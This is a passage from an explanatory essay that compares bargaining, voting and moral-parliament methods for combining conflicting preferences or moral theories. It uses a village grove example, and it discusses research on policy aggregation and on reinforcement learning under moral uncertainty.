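If the default gives each woman her worst available score, Ada accepts any q from 0 upwards and Cora accepts any q up to 1. The formula then gives q = w. This is random dictatorship, in which the village draws one person by lot and takes her favourite action. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this equivalence for two moral theories. For equal weights, other bargaining rules give the same answer. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* states that in problems containing only the default and each person's best point, every standard solution gives both people at least as much as a fair coin toss between their best points.

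A good third action changes this. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, option C is worth the reverse, option B is worth 0.7 to both, and the default is worth 0 to both. A coin toss between A and C gives each theory an expected 0.5. With equal weights, the product of the two theories' expected values is 0.25 for the coin toss and 0.49 for B. The rule picks B for certain whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Thin is similar in the grove example, since it is neither Ada's favourite nor Cora's but gives both of them something.

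### Choosing the default

The default affects the result even if the list of actions stays the same, because someone who would lose little without an agreement has a strong bargaining position. Suppose a neighbour offers to rent the unfenced grove for grazing, which raises Cora's score for Leave, the default, from 20 to 50. The other scores stay the same, but the probability of Fence falls from 0.23 to 0.05. Cora's gain from Thin has shrunk to 20, so shifting probability from Thin to Fence now takes away a larger share of her gain.

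In the extreme case, the default is one person's sole favourite. If the village has already signed a contract to fell the trees, Clear happens unless all three agree on something else. Cora, whose favourite is Clear, cannot gain from any agreement, so she can refuse every proposal and the village will clear the grove.

Law or custom often determines what happens if the parties don't agree. Moral theories inside one person's head have no such fallback, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates. One is an external default, such as doing nothing. Another is the anti-utopia point, which combines each party's worst available score. A third is random dictatorship. These fallbacks lead to different lotteries in the grove example when the parties have equal weights.

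| Default | Default scores for Ada, Ben and Cora | Fence | Thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 40, 30, 20 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Everyone's worst score | 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Random dictatorship | 50, 53, 60 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Thin already gives Ada a gain of 50 when gains are measured from everyone's worst score, so there is less reason to lower the others' scores to raise hers. If gains are measured from random dictatorship instead, Thin gives her no gain, so the rule has to add some chance of Fence. It cannot add much, because Cora gains only 10 from Thin.

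Another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples shows a flaw in the worst-score default. Abdullah runs a grants programme and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only that of humans. He has four applications.

| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
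| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives the two theories equal credence. Without the rat experiment, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, since the other two projects have products of zero. With the rat experiment, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and cash transfers win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. Adding a project that neither theory would recommend has changed the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only over Pareto optimal options, which would exclude the rat experiment.

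A badly chosen default can also override the weights. Suppose again that only Ada and Cora decide between Fence and Clear, and that Ada has a tenth of the weight. With everyone's worst score as the default, Ada gets Fence with probability 0.1. Now suppose that if they fail to agree, the province will fell the grove itself and fine the village. Ada scores this at 0, the same as Clear, but Cora scores it at −1,000, so she would accept any lottery to avoid it. In the formula, her limit for q rises from 1 to 12.2. A tenth of that is more than 1, so the rule picks Fence for certain.

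In general, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show, the rule picks Ada's favourite outright if w(Ada) / w(Cora) is larger than the product of two fractions:

- what Cora loses if the village chooses Fence instead of Clear, divided by her gain from Fence over the default; and
- Ada's gain from Fence over the default, divided by what she loses if the village chooses Clear instead of Fence.

Here the ratio of weights is 1/9, or about 0.11, and the product of the fractions 90/1,010 and 100/100 is about 0.09. This result would be unsurprising in an actual negotiation, since Cora is desperate for a deal. The method is much harder to defend as a fair way of deciding, because a village that gave Cora nine tenths of the weight presumably did not intend her to lose every time she had the most to fear.

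### Compromises and coin tosses

Suppose the village could also fence half the grove and clear the other half, a compromise that Ada scores at 50 and Cora at 55. A fair coin toss between Fence and Clear would give them the same expected scores. Nash's rule therefore ranks the coin toss and the compromise equally, although the toss gives one woman everything and the other nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against the rule. In their example, James wants to divide a charitable budget between fighting poverty and helping animals because he is unsure how to compare the two. With everyone's worst score as the default, and values that rise in proportion to spending, Nash's rule supports splitting the money according to his credences. But it equally supports tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. They doubt that people who want to split the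 money would be equally happy with the coin.

The objection is weaker against a group whose members report their own scores. If Ada preferred half a fence to an even chance of a whole one, she would score the half fence above 50, and the rule would take this into account. But the rule cannot take into account a wish held by the village as a whole to avoid having winners and losers. Adding the scores has the same limitation, because any rule that uses only expected scores treats the two arrangements alike.

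Nash's rule does call for a lottery more often than a weighted sum does. A sum with fixed weights never ranks a lottery above all of the actions in it, so the village could always choose a single action. Nash's rule strictly prefers the lottery between Fence and Thin to either action. In the proof, the totals for Fence and Thin are equal because the rule in effect weights each person by 1 divided by their gain, and these weights change with the problem. If the village's choices reflected a preference ordering, that ordering would violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The axiom says that mixing each of two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged, and Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to obey it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out the violation but do not count it as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to adding up expected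 values must break some axiom of expected utility.

Another of their examples shows that Nash's rule favours equality in expected gains, which may not lead to equality in actual gains. There are two equally likely states of the world and two parties, whose values are on a common scale with a default of zero. Act a gives the first party 2 and the second 1 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Act b gives the first party 2 and the second 1 in both states. Summing the expected gains ranks the acts equally. Nash's rule ranks a higher, because the expected gains multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for a and 2 × 1 = 2 for b. Yet under either act, one party ends up with twice as much as the other.

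### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most criticized of Nash's axioms. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash later had misgivings about it, and that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that removing options can hurt one person's position more than another's. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) likewise argues that the axiom keeps a solution from adequately reflecting shifts in bargaining power. In the grove, removing Clear from the list does not change Nash's lottery. Cora might object that while Clear was on the list she could hope for some chance of it, and that giving up this hope was a concession.

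For bargaining between two people, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the axiom. In Roth's version, the replacement is a monotonicity condition, which requires that nobody end up worse off when new options appear but nobody's best possible gain changes. A person's best possible gain is the most that person could get without pushing anybody below the default. Together with the other three axioms, the condition picks out the Pareto-optimal option that gives both people the same fraction of their best possible gains.

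Applying this to the grove starts with each villager's best possible gain. Ada's is 51.7, from a draw that picks Fence with probability 5/6 and Thin with probability 1/6, which leaves Cora exactly at her default. Ben's is 70, from Thin alone. Cora's is 56, from a draw that picks Thin with probability 4/5 and Clear with probability 1/5, which leaves Ada exactly at her default.

But with three people, equal fractions can be wasteful. Roth gives an example in which one option is worth 0, 1 and 1 to three people, another is worth 1, 0 and 1, and the default is worth nothing to anyone. The third person's gain always equals the sum of the other two, so all three gains can be equal only if everyone gets nothing. Roth proves that for three or more people, no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and the monotonicity condition at once.

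The same thing happens in the grove. The highest equal fraction all three can get is 48%, which requires a 17% chance of Clear. Clear mainly holds Ben down to the others' fraction. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) avoids this waste by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

| Rule | Fence | Thin | Clear | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Cora's gain |
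|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 | 21.6 | 60.8 | 36.1 |
| Exactly equal fractions | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 24.9 | 33.7 | 26.9 |
| Imai | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 | 27.1 | 56.3 | 29.4 |

All three villagers prefer Imai's lottery to the one with exactly equal fractions. It gives Ada and Cora about 53% of their best possible gains and Ben 80%. Compared with Nash's lottery, it is better for Ada and worse for the other two.

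Imai's rule also addresses Cora's complaint. If Clear is removed from the list, her best possible gain falls from 56 to 50 and the probability of Fence rises from 0.34 to 0.37, even though Clear had no chance of being chosen either way. Another variant, which Thomson attributes to Kalai and Robert Rosenthal, measures each person's hopes by their best score on the whole list, even if others would refuse that option. Combining this variant with Imai's method counts Clear at its full 80 points for Cora, and the probability of Fence drops to 0.29.

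It is not obvious that the village should reward such hopes. If anyone can add actions to the list, Cora has a reason to propose actions she would love and nobody else would accept, since this may raise her best possible gain. Under Nash's rule, a proposal that gets no probability does not affect the result, as long as it does not change the default.

### Whether stakes should count

Absolute stakes don't affect the result under either Nash's or Imai's rule. Suppose timber becomes so valuable that every one of Cora's scores matters ten times as much to her as before. The village's lottery stays the same, as it did when she only changed her scale.

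Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case where this seems wrong. A person has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Refraining might well be appropriate. But if the only options are to eat meat and to refrain, and the default is everyone's worst score, then under Nash's rule the person eats meat with probability 0.6, however terrible cannibalism is.

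Nash's rule does take into account how much an action matters to someone compared with the other actions on the list. In the earlier example, the compromise worth 0.7 wins because each party gives up only 0.3 relative to its favourite and avoids losing a further 0.7. This comparison is possible only if there are at least three options, or if the group bargains over several decisions at once, so that people can give way on the ones they care less about.

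One reason to ignore absolute stakes is that people with different world models have no good way to measure them. To line up Ada's scale with Cora's, the village would need to already know how much some outcome matters to each woman. Ada cares about the ancestors' presence, which does not exist in Cora's world model, and asking each woman how strongly she feels only gives another number on her own private scale. Nash's rule doesn't need a common scale, so nobody gains by multiplying all their scores by the same number, though people can still gain by misreporting the gaps between their scores.

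Counting stakes can also let an unlikely theory dominate a decision. In another case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but she has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. If she multiplies even a very small credence by that number, she will devote nearly all her time and money to insects. Under Nash's rule, a larger number of insects has no effect if it only scales up the theory's values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the rule is somewhat less prone to this kind of fanaticism than adding expected values, although a low-weight theory can still determine the choice if the default is unfavourable. They also doubt that fanaticism is always a mistake.

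However, people do seem to compare gains when they can. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), people bargained freely in the laboratory. Their agreements supported Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale independence. Some people accepted less than their default so that both sides would get equal amounts. This is good evidence that many people want to equalise what they can count. It is weaker evidence about the grove, where the villagers could count timber income but have no common measure for Ada's gain.

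Instead of using Nash's rule, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer to rescale each theory's values to the same range or variance and then add them. In the grove, adding scores with everyone's range set to 0–100 picks Thin with certainty, by 217 points to 160 for Fence. But rescaling removes absolute stakes as fully as Nash's rule does, so this sum would not help a villager who faced ruin. To help her, the village would have to compare people's interests by a standard outside their scores, such as a judgement that hunger is worse than disappointment.

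Under Nash's rule, such a villager's protection depends on the default, Leave. If Leave would keep her fed, she can refuse any lottery that she expects to be worse, however much the others want it. If Leave would ruin her, the rule puts her at a disadvantage. For example, if Cora scored Leave at −1,000 instead of 20 and the rest of the original table stayed the same, the probability of Fence, her least favourite of the other three actions, would rise from 0.23 to 0.75.

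## Voting over actions

A vote needs no default. "Leave" is one of the four actions on the list, and a villager who dislikes the winning action cannot refuse it. Some voting rules use only each person's ranking of the actions. Others also use the scores, which show how much that person prefers one action to another.

### Rankings and scores in the grove

The scores in the village's original table give these rankings, from best to worst:

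- Ada: Fence, Thin, Leave, Clear
- Ben: Thin, Fence, Leave, Clear
- Cora: Clear, Thin, Leave, Fence

Majority comparison holds a separate vote on every pair of actions. Thin beats Fence and Clear by two votes to one each, and Leave by three to none. Thin is therefore the Condorcet winner, the action that beats every other action in these votes. The Borda count gives an action one point for each action a voter ranks below it, so Thin gets 2 points from Ada, 3 from Ben and 2 from Cora.

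In range voting, each person scores every action on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, and the action with the highest total wins. A rule can also normalise each person's scores before adding them. Range normalisation sets the person's worst action to 0 and their best to 100. Variance normalisation subtracts the person's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread around that average.

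| Rule | Fence | Thin | Clear | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda points | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Range voting | 170 | 220 | 100 | 90 |
| Scores normalised by range | 160 | 217 | 100 | 81 |
| Scores normalised by variance | 0.72 | 2.03 | −1.26 | −1.50 |

Thin wins every time. The rules come apart only when the villagers' preferences or the list of actions change.

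### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can have all the properties one might want. Suppose there are at least three actions, and the rule must meet three conditions:

- For every possible combination of individual rankings, it produces a group ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles.
- It obeys the Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of any two actions depends only on how each person ranks those two.

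Arrow showed that such a rule makes somebody a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others think. The theorem applies fully to the village because it requires only that people rank the same list, whether their rankings come from beliefs about ancestors or about timber prices.

Majority comparison fails because it can produce cycles. Suppose Ben came to prefer Clear to Fence, and Cora came to prefer Fence to Thin. If we ignore Leave, Fence would beat Thin, Thin would beat Clear and Clear would beat Fence, each by two votes to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a response called the maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average when the group draws an action from each and measures the majority margin between the two. In the cycle, it gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. If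 there is a Condorcet winner, it always picks that action.

The Borda count never produces cycles but violates the condition on pairs. If Ada moved Thin from second place to last, and Cora moved Fence up one place, above Leave, Fence would lead Thin by 6 points to 5, even though nobody would have changed their mind about which of the two is better.

Arrow's theorem does not exclude voting rules that use scores. Range voting meets all the conditions if the condition on pairs allows the group to look at people's scores for the two actions. But it does so by treating a point from Ada as equal to a point from Cora. If the village rejects that comparison and insists on scale independence, as Nash did, Ada's 100 for Fence and 50 for Thin could just as well be 51 and 50. If the group may also look only at the scores for those two actions, only the order of Ada's scores can matter, and Arrow's theorem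 applies again.

Nash's bargaining rule avoids this problem because it measures every action from the default, so comparing two actions also involves the default's score. Normalised voting rules avoid it by using the scores of every action on the list, so their results can depend on which other actions are listed. Random dictatorship also avoids it, because nobody is the dictator before the draw.

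### What rankings leave out

Suppose the village also has to lay a path, either round the grove or through it.

| | Round | Through |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 50 | 55 |
| Cora | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 200 | 130 |

Majority comparison and the Borda count both send the path through the grove, by two to one, although Ben and Cora hardly mind which route it takes and Ada minds very much. Range voting sends it round the grove. Normalising by range over these two routes alone would not help Ada, because she would score the route round the grove 100 and the route through it 0, and Ben and Cora would do the reverse. To help her, the village would have to set the scales using a longer list, such as the two routes and the four actions for the grove. Ada's gap of 80 points would then show that the path matters to her nearly as much as the choice between Fence and Clear.

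Halpern and colleagues survey research on training language models from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, where the same loss of information occurs. Researchers measure this loss by distortion, the largest possible ratio, given what people reported, of the highest available total score to the chosen option's total. When people report exact rankings, this ratio has no upper limit, even if all scores must lie between 0 and 1. For example, if Ada scores the two routes at 1 and 0, while Ben and Cora each score them at 0 and 0.001, the majority chooses the second route, which has a total of 0.002, over the first, which has a total of 1.

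The ratio is limited if people sometimes make mistakes but make fewer when they care more, because the size of a majority then gives some indication of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues also report that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population. These results need many voters whose errors follow a known pattern, so three villagers would learn more by telling each other their scores.

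Some people can only rank the actions. Ada may be sure that she prefers Thin to Leave but unable to say whether the gap is 10 points or 30. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention that philosophers have applied voting to moral theories that only rank actions, but they think voting is unsuitable for theories that also say how much better one action is than another.

### Near-duplicate actions

There are many ways to build a fence, so suppose the list contains four versions of Fence, made of stone, oak, willow and wire, and everyone prefers them in that order. Ada ranks all four above Thin, Ben ranks them between Thin and Leave, and Cora ranks them last. The stone fence then gets 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 Borda points and Thin gets 2 + 6 + 5 = 13, so the village builds the stone fence.

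| Versions of Fence on the list | Borda points for the best version | Borda points for Thin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 |

Each extra version gives the stone fence three points, one from each villager, but gives Thin only two, because Ada prefers any fence to Thin. The effect depends on everyone preferring the same version. If the villagers were indifferent among the four fences, and a tie counted as half a point, each fence would get 9.5 points and Thin would get 13.

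The village's choices also don't fit a single ranking. The Borda count picks the stone fence from the list of seven, but it would pick Thin if the stone fence were the only alternative. Hild's independence condition permits this because it lets the group recount the points for each list. The Borda count can therefore be unaffected by more detailed world models and still give a different result when actions are added to the list.

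Voting theorists call actions clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed the requirement that removing a clone should not change the result, except that another clone may replace a winning one (Delemazure, *Independence of Approximate Clones*, 2026). The Borda count fails this requirement, and so does plurality voting, in which each person votes for one favourite (*Obvious Independence of Clones*, 2022). Under plurality, clones usually hurt each other by splitting the vote.

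Delemazure discusses three ranking rules that do meet the requirement:

- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the action with the fewest first places.
- Ranked Pairs accepts majority results in order of size, skipping any that would complete a cycle.
- Schulze's rule compares actions by the strongest chain of majority victories leading from one to the other.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so both choose Thin however many fences are on the list. Instant runoff may not choose Thin. After the actions that nobody ranks first are eliminated, the stone fence, Thin and Clear have one first-place vote each. If the tie-break then eliminates Thin, Ben's vote passes to the stone fence, which wins even though two of the three villagers prefer Thin to it. None of the three rules uses scores, so none would help Ada with the path.

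Their protection also weakens when the clones are imperfect. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, removing an approximate clone can change the result under all three rules, even if only a tiny share of voters rank something between the two. But in data from Scottish local elections, jury-style deliberations and figure-skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner. This is less reassuring for a village of three, where one voter with an unusual ranking is a third of the electorate.

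Adding duplicate options does not change the winner under range voting on a fixed scale. Thin still has 220, however many fences score about 170. Normalising by range works almost as well, because copies barely change anyone's best and worst scores. Normalising by variance works less well, because adding three exact copies of Fence puts most of the list close to Ben's average and raises his weight in the total by 29%, although Thin still wins. The drawback of using scores is that the village has to compare people's scales, and people can exaggerate.

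Another remedy is to give similar actions less weight. The usual statistical method for learning from comparisons ranks a language model's answers by their Borda counts, so many paraphrases of one answer can distort the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it. In the village, each of the four fences would count as a quarter of an action. If each action also gets half its own weight in points, as if it tied with itself, the stone fence gets about 7.6 points and Thin gets 8.5.

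This remedy requires somebody to decide which actions are close, and that depends on a world model. For Ben, pruning after an elder has asked the ancestors' permission is a near-duplicate of pruning without asking, while for Ada they are 60 points apart. If the village adopted Ben's measure of distance, it would be sharing part of his world model as well as a list of actions.

### Why a bad option shifts normalised scores

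Suppose someone also proposes burning the grove. Ada scores Burn at 0, the same as Clear. Ben and Cora score it at −150, because the fire could spread to the marsh and the barns. Everyone prefers Thin to Burn, so Burn cannot win, but adding it changes the totals normalised by range.

| | Fence | Thin | Clear | Leave | Burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Burn | 160 | 217 | 100 | 81 | |
| With Burn | 248 | 238 | 160 | 180 | 0 |

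Burn stretches Ben's and Cora's scales, as the imagined shrine stretched Ada's. Ben's preference for Thin over Fence shrinks from 40 points to 16, and Cora's from 67 to 24, while Ada's preference for Fence stays at 50, so the village now chooses Fence. Normalising by variance produces the same switch.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy for the worst-score default also works here. If the village measures the spread only among Pareto optimal options, it excludes Burn and Leave, because everyone prefers Thin to both, and Thin wins again. But the remedy doesn't exclude an action that one person loves and everyone else dreads. A scale fixed in advance would avoid the problem only if it already extended low enough to score an option as bad as Burn.

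### Voting at every step

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) set out to train a program to act when its designer is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has a credence (the probability that it is right) and its own values for actions, which may not be comparable with another theory's. The program chooses each action by holding a vote among the theories.

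Their first method, Nash voting, is named after Nash's theory of equilibrium, not his bargaining rule. A separate learning program represents each theory and has a budget of votes to cast for or against any action over a whole series of decisions. The action with the largest total, weighted by credence, wins. The alternative, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics because it computes the votes directly from each theory's values, dividing them by their standard deviation across actions, averaged over the situations that arise.

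Ecoffet and Lehman tested both on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless somebody intervenes. Their utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and their deontological theory counted only harm the program itself caused.

| Test | Options | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing, or switch the trolley to a track with one person on it | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X grows |
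| Double | Do nothing, push one man in the way, or switch to a track with two people | Practically never chooses the compromise, switching | Chooses switching if the credences are similar |
| Doomsday | The classic options, plus a disaster that both theories rank last | Unaffected by the disaster option | Often changes from switching to doing nothing |

Nash voting ignores stakes in the classic test because each program has only one decision to influence, so it uses its whole vote budget on its favourite option, even if its preference is slight. With two trolley problems in a row, and X unknown in the second, the programs saved votes if the first had low stakes. Compromises also appeared occasionally when the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face.

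The doomsday result has the same cause as the village's switch to Fence. The utilitarian theory assigns −1 to switching, −X to doing nothing and −300 to doomsday, while the deontological theory assigns them −1, 0 and −10. In a simplified version with one decision, equal credences and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, variance voting without doomsday selects switching if X is above about 6. With doomsday included, X would have to be above 32, because doomsday increases the utilitarian standard deviation far more than the deontological one.

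These experiments used tiny grid worlds with one training run per variant, and Nash voting was often unstable. They show that the flaws can occur, but not how often they would occur in more realistic decisions.

Voting step by step also makes scores harder to work out, since the value of an action depends on later votes. Ada's 50 for Thin is too high if she expects next year's vote to clear whatever remains. Ecoffet and Lehman warn against a standard training method that would in effect score actions for each theory as if that theory alone decided every later action. They instead score each action assuming that the group's actual policy will continue.

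### Voting on whole policies

The village could instead vote once, on a policy for several years, but even a simple problem has too many policies for anyone to rank them all. If the village chooses among four actions each year for five years, and makes one yes-or-no observation between each year and the next, there are 4³¹ policies, or more than 10¹⁸.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, replace counting with geometry. They assume a Markov decision process, in which the group can see the current state, and the state and the chosen action determine the odds of the next one. Over a long period, each policy produces a set of frequencies d(s, a), the fraction of the time that the group is in state s and takes action a. These frequencies cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and for each state s they satisfy

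Σₐ d(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′),

where P gives the odds of moving from one state to another. In words, the time spent in a state matches how often other states, or the same state, lead to it. The frequencies that meet these conditions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and each point in it corresponds to a policy.

A person's value for a policy is a weighted sum of its frequencies, with that person's rewards as the weights. The policies that someone likes less than a given one therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. A policy's Borda score is the fraction of the polytope's volume on that side, added up over everyone. This score doesn't depend on the scale anyone uses for their rewards.

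Suppose the village uses a meadow each year for grazing, hay or bees. Ada dislikes only the grazing, Ben only the hay and Cora only the bees. With a single state, a policy is three frequencies that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. If each activity gets a third of the years, Ada prefers this policy to all those with more grazing, which make up (2/3)² = 4/9 of the triangle, and the fraction is the same for Ben and Cora. No policy can give all three a higher fraction, because some activity always takes up at least a third of the years.

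The Borda count would not choose equal thirds, which scores 4/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 1.33, because grazing every year scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, even though it is the policy Ada likes least. *Policy Aggregation* also considers a rule called max-quantile, which makes the smallest fraction as large as possible and chooses equal thirds. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity is one such policy, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

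One test of the rules used a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time, while different people care about different warehouses. When five people each cared about one warehouse, the Gini index of inequality was 0.02 for both max-quantile and the Borda count, and 0.44 for a rule that added up everyone's raw rewards. The simulation had deliberately put people's penalties on different scales, so a sum of normalised rewards would have been a stronger baseline, but it was not tested. Some of the voting rules are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is infeasible in general, even approximately, though it was manageable in the experiments.

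Measuring volume doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates. If the village lists grazing twice, once with sheep and once with goats, and nobody cares which animals graze, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron with two grazing corners. More of the possible policies now involve a lot of grazing, so Ada prefers 74% of them to equal thirds, up from 44%, while the figure for Ben and Cora falls to 30%. Max-quantile therefore raises the share of grazing from 33% to 53%.

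### When people disagree about the dynamics

*Policy Aggregation* assumes that everyone has the same states, actions and probabilities of moving between states, and that only their rewards differ. The theories in Ecoffet and Lehman's work also share one environment, unlike the owners in Critch and Russell's more general setting.

Suppose the meadow is either green or bare, and the policy is to graze it when it is green and rest it when it is bare. Ada thinks a year's grazing makes a green meadow bare 50% of the time, and a year's rest restores a bare one 50% of the time, so she expects grazing in 50% of years. Cora thinks grazing makes it bare only 10% of the time and rest restores it 90% of the time, so she expects grazing in 90% of years. The same policy gives different frequencies in their two models. No policy could produce Cora's frequencies in Ada's model, because a meadow that was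 bare in only 10% of years could not recover often enough to offset so much grazing.

The volumes then no longer mean the same thing for both women, since the same set of policies may fill half of Ada's polytope and a tenth of Cora's. The guarantee of 1/e also fails, because the centre of Ada's polytope corresponds to a different policy from the centre of Cora's. If the two women also recognise different states, their polytopes may have different numbers of dimensions.

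Alamdari and colleagues let rewards reflect subjective beliefs, so Ada can give grazing a low reward because she thinks the ancestors resent it. But the rewards depend only on the current state and action. If Ada believes the ancestors leave for good the first time anyone grazes the meadow, her loss depends on the whole history, and rewards for green and bare meadows can't express it.

The villagers can still vote on a short list of policies, because each can score a policy using their own model. They can also use the geometric method on lotteries over that list. Everyone agrees on the odds in each lottery, and each person's score is a weighted sum of those odds, so the 1/e guarantee holds again. But the volumes now depend on which policies someone put on the list.

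Later research changes other parts of the problem. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) argue that each moral theory needs its own representation of a situation, such as numbers for utilitarianism and duties for deontology. They plan sequences of actions with a procedure that judges decisions in hindsight, and test it on the choice of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how the circumstances of a decision affect the credence each theory deserves, and so the result of combining the theories. Under this approach, the village would have to agree on the weights again for each kind of decision.

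*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses the Nash product to write joint statements. It finds the lottery over finished texts with the largest product of expected utilities, then converts that lottery into probabilities for each next piece of text. People don't disagree about the effects of actions here, because everyone can see which text results from a series of choices.

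*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) combines several reward functions using a family of averages that includes the ordinary and the geometric mean. It compares two procedures. The first takes each person's expected total reward and then averages across people. The second averages across people for each possible course of events and then takes the expectation. The second procedure can score a compromise differently from a coin toss that gives one person everything, which Nash's rule cannot. But it requires a single probability for each course of events, so people with different world models can use only the first.

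## Moral parliaments: delegates who trade and vote

The rules described so far calculate a decision from everyone's scores or rankings. A moral parliament adds a round of negotiation before the vote, so that people can give way on one matter in return for support on another.

### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a moral parliament for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary assembly, in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain over issues and then vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, might live selfishly but give some of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival. The utilitarian delegates would care most about that issue, so they would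 trade away their votes on other issues to win it. Bostrom calls the parliament a metaphor and leaves many details open.

Under ordinary majority rule, the egoist delegates could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. A bloc with 10 of 100 seats then believes it controls a 10% chance of getting its way on each issue, and can trade these chances. Without the delegates' knowledge, the parliament always adopts the option with the most votes, so the person never leaves a decision to luck.

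### Proportional chances voting

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this device into a rule they call proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. The rule amounts to random dictatorship if delegates make no deals, but if they do, the winning vote may be for a compromise that was nobody's favourite.

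In the main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She enjoys pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry, and she divides her credence among four moral views.

| View | Seats out of 100 | Meals it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine or curry |

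Kira would eat the pork pie if she followed the view in which she has the most credence, and the linguine if she chose the meal most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

This result seems to depend on the delegates having more than one decision to make. Curry is the worst meal for the 40 human-welfare delegates, so they can only lose by agreeing to it unless they get something in return on another decision. If dinner were the only item on the agenda, they would settle for linguine more readily.

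Deceiving the delegates about the rule can also backfire. Suppose they make no deals, and the 20 delegates who only want to avoid pork happen to vote for curry. Pork pie then gets 40 votes, and linguine and curry get 30 each. The 60 delegates who oppose pork see no reason to unite behind one meal, since they believe pork has a 40% chance either way. But the parliament adopts the option with the most votes, so Kira eats the pork pie.

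### Delegates for people instead of theories

Kira's delegates disagree about whether a clam's welfare matters, but not about how many clams are in the linguine. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model, too, every theory uses the same probabilities for an action's outcomes. Delegates for Ada, Ben and Cora, however, would each use a different world model.

This affects how the village allocates seats. Kira's credences determine the size of each delegation, but the village has no credences of its own. If Ada's seats depended on how likely her neighbours think it is that the ancestors exist, she would get very few, and their beliefs would reduce her influence much as they do under separate pooling. Giving villagers equal seats would reflect a judgement that each has an equal claim to decide, whoever is right about the ancestors.

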